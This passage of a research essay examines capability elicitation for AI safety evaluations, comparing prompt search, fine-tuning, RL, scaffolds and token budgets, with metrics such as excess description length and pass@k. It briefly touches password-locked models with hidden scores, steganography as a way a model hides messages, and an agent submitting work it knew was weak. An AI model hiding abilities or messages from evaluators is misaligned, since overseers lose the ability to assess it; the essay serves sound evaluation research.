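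Other work suggests that how well prompt optimisation and fine-tuning do depends heavily on the task and budget. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search also gave competitive results, while GRPO did better on some tasks. The review distinguishes how quickly a method finds good behaviour from what it could eventually produce. A prompt optimiser that does well with few rollouts may just be getting better feedback. An upper bound depends on the best result anyone will eventually get, so a win after a few thousand rollouts doesn't show which method would eventually do better.

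GEPA can also fail completely. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to use it to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions only where people would, but after about 8,000 evaluations GEPA had found no prompt better than the original. *p1* (2026) found that GEPA barely improved a model on sets of varied reasoning problems, although it did well on IFBench. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that 71% of GEPA runs on one model returned the starting prompt unchanged when limited to 250 evaluations, compared with 5% when limited to 1,000. A developer whose automated prompt search finds no improvement has therefore learned little about what better prompts could do.

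Some of the gains from prompt search have little to do with ability. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The gain came largely from telling the model to give only the final answer after its reasoning, and to write it in a form the marking program accepted, such as an exact value instead of a decimal. Fine-tuning can teach these conventions too, and a marking program that accepted more formats would make them unnecessary.

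Better fine-tuning would probably have restored the bound on at least some of GEPA's tasks. The developer can run RL for longer, and can also search for prompts first and then train with the best one in place. Neither requires knowing the prompt that an outsider will eventually find. But in the work described here, nobody has repeated the original HotpotQA comparison this way, and a 19-point deficit is large.

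### Why does fine-tuning fall short?

A prompt that asks for reasoning can do better than fine-tuning on demonstrations that contain only final answers. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do much more computation before it answers if it writes out its reasoning. Fine-tuning on final answers alone trains the model to answer immediately, so the fine-tuned model may do worse than the prompted original even if every demonstration is correct.

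A small experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows that the order matters. They invented a strange version of differentiation in which, for example, 35^x · sin(x) becomes sin(x) · 35^x + x^35 · meep(x). Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each answer came after a line that named the types of function involved. When the same line came after the answer, it didn't give the same improvement. A model can use an intermediate step only if it writes the step first. (Lines written by a language model, with a prompt that nobody had tuned, didn't help either.)

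Developers can avoid this problem by including reasoning steps in the demonstrations, or by using RL that rewards the final answer and lets the model choose its own reasoning. If they can't write suitable reasoning steps, they should at least compare the fine-tuned model's score with the original model's score when the original is allowed to reason before answering.

The same experiment shows that fine-tuning often needs more examples than a prompt does. With few examples, the model usually did better when it saw them in its prompt. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, whereas fine-tuning improved steadily with more. When examples are in the prompt, the model can use what it already knows about following them, while fine-tuning has to find a change in the weights that works for new problems as well as the training ones. The remedy is more data, which may be expensive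 for tasks that only a few experts can demonstrate. If the fine-tuned model's score is still rising when the examples run out, the developer hasn't reached a limit.

Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can also replace a model's strategy with a worse one. Clymer's post for Redwood Research gives the example of steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary text. A model may be much better at some of the many ways to do this than at others, and the people writing demonstrations can't easily guess which ones suit it. SFT on their examples pushes the model towards their methods, while a prompt that only states the goal lets it use its own.

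RL can find strategies that no person would demonstrate, but only if the model tries them. Clymer suggests training one model to propose the strategies people would think of after a long time, and another to check that the main model carries them out competently. This might help a lot with strategies that people overlooked, but a model trained to predict human suggestions is unlikely to propose something that would never occur to a human. None of the four cases tests this explanation well. The GSM8K result is consistent with it, but the difference between the models could explain that result just as easily.

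Earlier training can also make a model harder to train. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with RL and then tried to train it on HoVer-hard. Its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, although the original model could learn the task. In another run, they trained one model on three tasks in a row. On the second task, code prediction, RL raised its score only from 18.5% to 21.1% in 200 steps, while RL combined with GEPA reached 39.8%. A developer who wants to test a model for ten dangerous abilities should therefore start each test from the original weights, even though this costs more, because training the same copy on all ten in sequence could make the later scores far too low.

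Clymer imagines a model that learns on the job for a month. Training may have no equivalent to learning over such a long period. If the training algorithm can't handle a sequence that long, more data and better settings won't help. Clymer points out that password-locking can't check for this problem either. It requires knowing the model's hidden score, which nobody can know for month-long learning until someone has already got the model to do it. A developer would have to let the model work for a month and measure what it had learned.

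## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability that no prompt could have brought out. The bound then still holds, but it may be too loose to be useful. Suppose a developer won't release a model that could score above 75% on some dangerous task. The best possible prompt would get 40%, but a fine-tuned copy scores 85%. The developer then withholds a model that would have been safe to offer to users who can only prompt it, or pays for unnecessary safeguards.

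A model that can translate French but treats the prompt as a story to continue only has to learn what the user wants. One demonstration or a better prompt might be enough. Fine-tuning can also teach a model information it has never seen, such as a company's private codebook that assigns one of 1,024 code words at random to each of 1,000 products. No prompt that leaves out the codebook's contents could get the right code words from the original weights.

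In both cases the score is low before training and high afterward, so the scores alone can't tell an evaluator which case it is.

### Measuring what training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from its training examples. The procedure is:

- Before training on each example, record the probability p that the current model gives to the correct answer. The loss is −log₂ p, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten.
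- Train on that example, then go on to the next one.
- Add up the losses from this first pass through the data.
- Finish training, with more passes if they help, and measure the average loss on separate test questions.

With n training examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on the test questions.

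The sum in brackets is the number of bits that Alice, who has the questions and answers, would need to send the answers to Bob, who has only the questions. They start with identical models and train them in the same way, so Alice can send each answer in a code based on the current model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives high probability takes few bits. The term n × L_test is the number of bits that n new answers would take with the final model. The difference is the information in Alice's message that now helps to predict new answers.

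If the answers are random, the EDL should be about zero. With four equally likely options, each answer takes two bits to encode, so 1,000 answers take 2,000 bits. The model may memorise all of them, but 1,000 new answers would still take 2,000 bits, so the EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0.

In another of the paper's toy models, a learner chooses among m possible rules. Suppose m is 1,024 and each rule gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer then takes ten bits to encode and identifies the rule, so later answers take no further bits. This is a simple picture of a model that already has the ability it needs, so training only has to select it.

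The codebook resembles a toy model in which the learner must encounter many separate concepts. With 1,000 products in random order, it takes about 7,500 examples on average to see every product at least once. An ideal learner, which remembers everything after one look, would have these values in bits:

| Training examples | EDL, choosing a rule | Per example | EDL, learning the codebook | Per example |
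|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 2,646 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 9,995 | 1.0 |

The first codebook entry takes ten bits but helps with only one test question in 1,000, so the average test loss falls only to 9.99 bits. The EDL is 0.01.

Donoway and colleagues expect the same pattern in real models. If training reveals an ability, the total EDL should be small compared with the improvement, and the EDL per example should fall as the dataset grows. If training teaches an ability, the total should be large, and the EDL per example may rise for a while. A low EDL suggests a hidden ability only if performance has improved a lot, because a training run that has no effect also has an EDL near zero. Learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve, so they recommend counting only the loss on the answer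 itself.

The EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. With a very low learning rate, even a model that only has to choose a rule could need hundreds of examples, and each one would add to the EDL. The paper covers only supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who uses reinforcement learning (RL) can't apply it yet. Its other stated limits are that the toy models leave out much of real learning, and that the EDL measures how much prediction improves but not how the model achieves this.

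The EDL is also an imperfect measure of what prompts can do. A 20-token prompt can carry at most about 332 bits, which is enough to choose among 1,024 rules but not to specify a 10,000-bit codebook. But a user who has the codebook can paste it into a longer prompt, which in principle would take only about 600 tokens. A high EDL is therefore weak evidence that users who supply documents can't get the ability by prompting. A low EDL doesn't guarantee that a working prompt exists either, because a small change to the weights may have no equivalent in words.

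### How little training is enough?

*Bits That Count*, which applies the EDL to real models, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to reach comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

Donoway and colleagues also changed which case a model was in by first teaching it a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. This reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100, and the EDL began to follow the pattern for a hidden ability. This is better evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because those could differ in other ways.

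*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a related experiment in which training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to 50% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights hold only 3,200 bits, less than a third of the codebook, which leaves very little room to teach a complicated skill. However, the comparison is with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a prompt could have closed.

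Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning could store 3.95 bits of random data per weight. If that rate holds, a model with eight billion weights could store about three million of these codebooks. A developer who trains all the weights on a large dataset can therefore teach the model a great deal without intending to.

Earlier work gives some reason to think that a small amount of fine-tuning usually doesn't teach a model new abilities. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew, because they had written some directly into the weights and instilled others by training on artificial grammars. When a relevant ability already existed, fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper", a small change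 to how the model used that ability. Removing a few weights or neurons often made the model use the original ability again. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, a few steps of further training brought it back.

One of their tasks also shows how a fine-tuned model's score can be misleading. The researchers take a model that can already count one letter, say *a*, and train it to count *b*. If every training string has exactly five more *b*s than *a*s, the model can get full marks by counting the *a*s and adding five. It would pass a test made in the same way but fail on ordinary strings. An evaluator who used such a test would overestimate what the model could do in practice.

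Jain and colleagues got similar results with language models trained on simple children's stories, but all the models they studied were far simpler than a commercial one. They also fine-tuned with a low learning rate, so their results are better evidence that *light* fine-tuning reveals abilities than that fine-tuning never teaches them.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the original model?

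RL seems less likely to teach something completely new, because it can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

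1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of being solved in 256 attempts. To reduce random error, the researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They average this over all the problems.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the RL method GRPO and tested it on 821 difficult mathematics problems:

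| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. The same original model solved, at least once, 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A different RL-trained version of it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

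The pattern has exceptions. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, all six RL methods tested scored slightly higher than the original model at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the original model hadn't.

By contrast, a model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its original version at every k tested. This means that demonstrations from a much stronger model are more likely than RL to teach new abilities, so they may give a looser upper bound.

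### Many attempts as another estimate

An evaluator can measure pass@k without any training, by sampling the original model many times and counting a problem as solvable if any attempt succeeds. With 256 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B reaches 69%, compared with 28% for a single attempt after RL. A user can get that 69% if they can check the answers. Someone who wants a program that breaks into a computer can often check it by running it. A developer who used the 28% as an upper bound would badly underestimate what this user could get from the model.

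A user who can't recognise the correct answer gets much less than pass@k suggests. Pass@k is also not a strict upper limit. Yue and colleagues used simple prompts without worked examples, and with better prompts the model might have solved problems it failed 256 times, without any change to its weights.

Guessing can also inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each. Guessing is much less likely to produce a computer program that passes a good set of tests.

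Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among school mathematics problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 out of 25 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. Among the hardest AIME problems, five out of six did, excluding one unclear case. The curves looked similar after they removed 12 AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning.

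Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think guessing matters more than this. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer and the reasoning were both correct. By this measure, an RL-trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its original version on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because those problems came out after the original model's training data ended.

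Their explanation is that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose half of the model's attempts use sound reasoning and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and succeed 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts average 0.35 above that and flawed ones 0.35 below. RL therefore makes sound reasoning more likely, even though it rewards only the final answer.

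However, the advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on a test with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their results make it less likely that the original model reasons as well as the trained one, but they don't show that the original could never find the same solutions with more attempts or a better prompt.

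### Can RL lose some abilities while adding others?

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it has gained new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most RL updates train the model on problems it can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its true success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems.

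In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed on a larger number that the original had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

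This is probably the strongest reply to Yue and colleagues, since it explains why scores fall and shows that a change in training can reverse the decline. But 256 failures don't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it still has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore have been rare ones that RL made common.

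*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why it is hard to distinguish revealing an ability from teaching it. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never produce a success. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the whole solution works about 12% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time before RL, but in practice it couldn't solve the problem. A prompt that made it check each step may or may not have had a similar effect.

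RL can also make a model lose solutions that an evaluator would want to count. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that this happens mainly on problems where correct answers are rare. The model may settle on a common wrong approach before it has sampled the correct one often enough for training to reinforce it. An evaluator who uses RL should therefore also test the original model with many attempts and keep the higher result.

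The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. It says RL mostly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, but may bring out new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. This is awkward for evaluators, because the abilities they worry about are often near that limit.

### Which evaluators need to know?

Whether training revealed the ability or taught it matters only if the fine-tuned score is above the developer's danger line and users are limited to sending prompts. In that case, the developer might argue that training taught the ability and that the unmodified model is safe to offer.

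A developer would need good evidence to claim that fine-tuning taught the ability, because being wrong could mean releasing a dangerous model. If a few examples, or a hundred trained weights, produce most of the gain, the developer should assume that a prompt could produce it too. If the gain takes thousands of examples and the EDL per example rises as examples are added, the claim is stronger, but the developer still has to consider what users could teach the model by uploading documents. For factual knowledge, Deeb and Roger's method of training on some facts and testing on unrelated ones can largely rule out that fine-tuning taught the tested facts. The method works less well for skills, since learning to solve some problems usually helps with others.

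Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters much less if users can train the weights, either by downloading them or through a paid fine-tuning service. These users can teach the model the ability themselves, so the developer has to count it as something the model can be made to do. The amount of information that training has to supply still affects how hard this is. As Donoway and colleagues note, people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more data and computing power. In a post for Redwood Research, Clymer mentions that developers can fine-tune just a "soft prompt", a trained prefix like the one in prefix-tuning, instead of the whole model. This leaves less room for teaching, so it may give a tighter estimate of what users could get from a prompt-only service, but users who can train all the weights could go well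 beyond that estimate.

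## How much can later prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets add?

A released model keeps the same weights until its developer replaces them, but the developer's test result goes out of date because people keep finding ways to get more out of the model. A year after the test, a user may have a new prompting method, a better scaffold, or enough money to let the model work on one task for days. The user may also use a newer AI system to write the prompts and build the scaffold.

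A fine-tuned model's score can bound what prompts achieve only with the scaffold and inference budget that the developer tested. Users may exceed that score with a later scaffold or a larger budget.

Suppose the original model scores 50% with the best prompt and the fine-tuned copy scores 60%. Someone later gives the original model a memory file and ten times as many tokens, and it scores 70%. The developer was right about prompts but underestimated what users could get. A copy fine-tuned with the memory file and the larger budget might have scored 80%, but the developer never trained one.

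Running the old fine-tuned copy with the new budget may not give a valid bound. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that RL with a fixed token limit makes a model more accurate within that limit but reduces what it gains from a larger budget. The experiments trained small models with limits of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, and an attempt that reached the limit without an answer earned no reward, which favours models that finish early. With a million tokens, the original weights could therefore do better than the fine-tuned ones.

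### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving a finished model and sorted them into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, solution selection (choosing among several answers) and data generation. Different techniques help with different tasks, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, if a model with a new scaffold scores as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no scaffold, the scaffold's gain is 5.

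Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and people who invent a technique tend to publish results for the tasks on which it works, so a typical gain may be smaller. Some of the techniques, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, also change the weights, which users of a hosted service can't do unless the developer sells fine-tuning.

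More tokens can also make up for less training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 operations needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 to reach the same score. But a weaker model can catch up by writing more only within a certain range.

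In 2024 METR measured the gains directly on 195 tasks, which included repairing servers, writing small programs and answering research questions. It tested agents, which are models in scaffolds that let them take one action after another, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time straight after its main training run. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time with the same scaffold.

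METR then improved the scaffold by adjusting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable as an agent once it has been competently fine-tuned to act as one.

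This somewhat supports an upper bound, because it suggests that most of the gain comes from training the developer can do before the test. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because OpenAI let it fine-tune only through a limited service. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the untuned GPT-4, so the 5% may be too low. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that point.

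### What do larger budgets add?

Newer models can make use of far more than 500,000 tokens, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found on hacking tasks (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so people outside government could afford one too.

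McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied whether the same thing happens outside hacking. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model had the same simple scaffold, a loop in which it takes an action, sees the result and takes another. The researchers then did three things to help it use more computation:

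- They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt.
- They used compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of its work whenever the conversation gets too long, and continues from the summary.
- They let it submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. In the other half, it learned only that the software had saved the answer.

The next table compares the usual budget in published tests with the largest budget in this experiment. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

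| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
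| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving at the 10-million limit, and nobody knows how far they would have gone. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. FrontierMath was in between, since the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. (The experiment used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a single problem is worth more than eight points.)

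Typical token budgets also vary a lot between tests of the same benchmark. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Some published tests of both benchmarks cap the budget at 1 million tokens or less, so a developer who used the same cap would miss most of this gain.

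AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. An agent can't check its answer to a medical question in these ways.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 9 when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The scores therefore apply to a user who can recognise a correct answer. In the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last submission.

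None of these gains came from a cleverly worded task prompt, and testing a fine-tuned model with a short budget and a single submission wouldn't have measured them.

### Why do newer models gain more?

A newer model could do better with a large budget by solving tasks that older models never solve, by solving the same tasks more often, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on six benchmarks, including a set of hacking puzzles. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six, were more reliable on five, and used fewer tokens on four.

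The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, switching to ten short attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%, but newer models tended to gain less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts. An evaluator who relies on pass@k with many short attempts can therefore miss problems that a newer model solves in one long attempt.

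The length of the task explains part of this. AISI compared how long skilled people take on hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve them, and found that longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's rough examples, work that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour's work needs millions, and a week's needs billions. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

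A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones only the newest models could have finished. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For the best models on hacking tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

A developer choosing a realistic test budget has to estimate what users would pay. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that spending on tokens can rise for two reasons. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more computation relative to what a person would cost for the same task. A $10 run is cheap if it replaces 14 hours of an expert's work, and a user with a serious purpose would probably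 pay far more. A test budget that is ample for a ten-minute task may therefore be much too small for a week-long one.

### How much does the scaffold matter?

When an evaluator changes the scaffold, the prompts and tools usually change too. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that a model has to fix. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that needs no scaffold, depending on prompt wording and sampling settings.

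This suggests that scaffolds have a larger effect on long tasks than wording has on short questions, though the models and tests differ. Epoch AI's comparison can't show which part of a scaffold made the difference. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed". Bad test problems affect both scaffolds, so they cast more doubt on the scores than on the gap between them.

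A more controlled experiment comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions for which an assistant has to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Five models answered 139 of these questions up to three times each with three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the simple loop of acting and observing.
- A scaffold with three roles, in which one copy of the model plans, another carries out the steps, and another rates the progress.
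- A scaffold in which the model first writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

The table shows how much better each model did with its best scaffold than with its worst, in percentage points. Starace first excluded attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
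| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of them, had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores hardly depended on the scaffold at either difficulty level.

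Opus's 28-point advantage probably comes only partly from how the scaffold organises the work. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so much of the gap may come from the tools. The gap also falls to 14 points if the faulty attempts count as failures. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money. With reasoning on, a model might do some of the planning without the scaffold forcing it to.

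Haiku gives cleaner evidence that structure matters, because its scores on the easier questions differed clearly between the two scaffolds with identical tools. It scored only 23% with the scaffold that had it write the whole plan first. A developer who had tested Haiku with that scaffold alone would have got a very low estimate and couldn't have told why from the score.

### One model, two scores on the same day

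In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got both 62.7% and 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results, which come from two scaffolds that ARC Prize calls "harnesses". (ARC Prize is the organisation that runs the benchmark.)

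With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. The developer can set how much a model reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize tried every setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
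|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Every result with the Provider Adapter, even with no reasoning, was far above every result with the Standard harness. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness, so the higher score didn't come from spending more.

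An earlier experiment by OpenAI helps to explain the gap. In July, its researchers couldn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on these games. They read its attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

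OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that a widely repeated comparison used different harnesses for the two models, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

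The two harnesses in ARC Prize's comparison ran Astra with the same weights and no outside tools, but they gave it different information when it chose its next move. This is a difference in prompts under a broad definition of a prompt, but no user could have closed the gap by rewording the instructions. Fine-tuning with the Standard harness would have trained the model to play without its earlier reasoning, which is harder than what it does in OpenAI's own products. A developer should at least test a model with every feature it sells.

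Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own scaffold, an even larger jump, against an official score of 30.16%. The company is advertising its product, so this is much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's measurements.

### When a better scaffold changes nothing

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether commercial coding scaffolds get more out of a model than an evaluator's simple ones on long software tasks. Companies have put a great deal of work into commercial scaffolds, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are each optimised for their maker's models. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions.

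METR repeatedly resampled its results to see whether any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed.

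These products may have been at a disadvantage, because people normally use them interactively and these runs had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, recognised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate improvements.

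The choice of scaffold made a 36-point difference on puzzle games but none on software tasks, probably because the scaffolds METR compared on the software tasks were all adequate. Each let the model run code, see the results and continue, whereas the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 did not provide something the model relied on. The Naptime scaffold, which greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory bugs, may also have supplied something the original test lacked. If this is right, a developer can expect large gains from fixing a defective setup but only small ones from refining a good one.

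A defect can be hard to see. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% result looked like a lack of ability until OpenAI's researchers read the transcripts, and they already had other evidence that the model could do more. A scaffold that seems adequate today may also lack something nobody has invented yet.

### What if an AI system does the eliciting?

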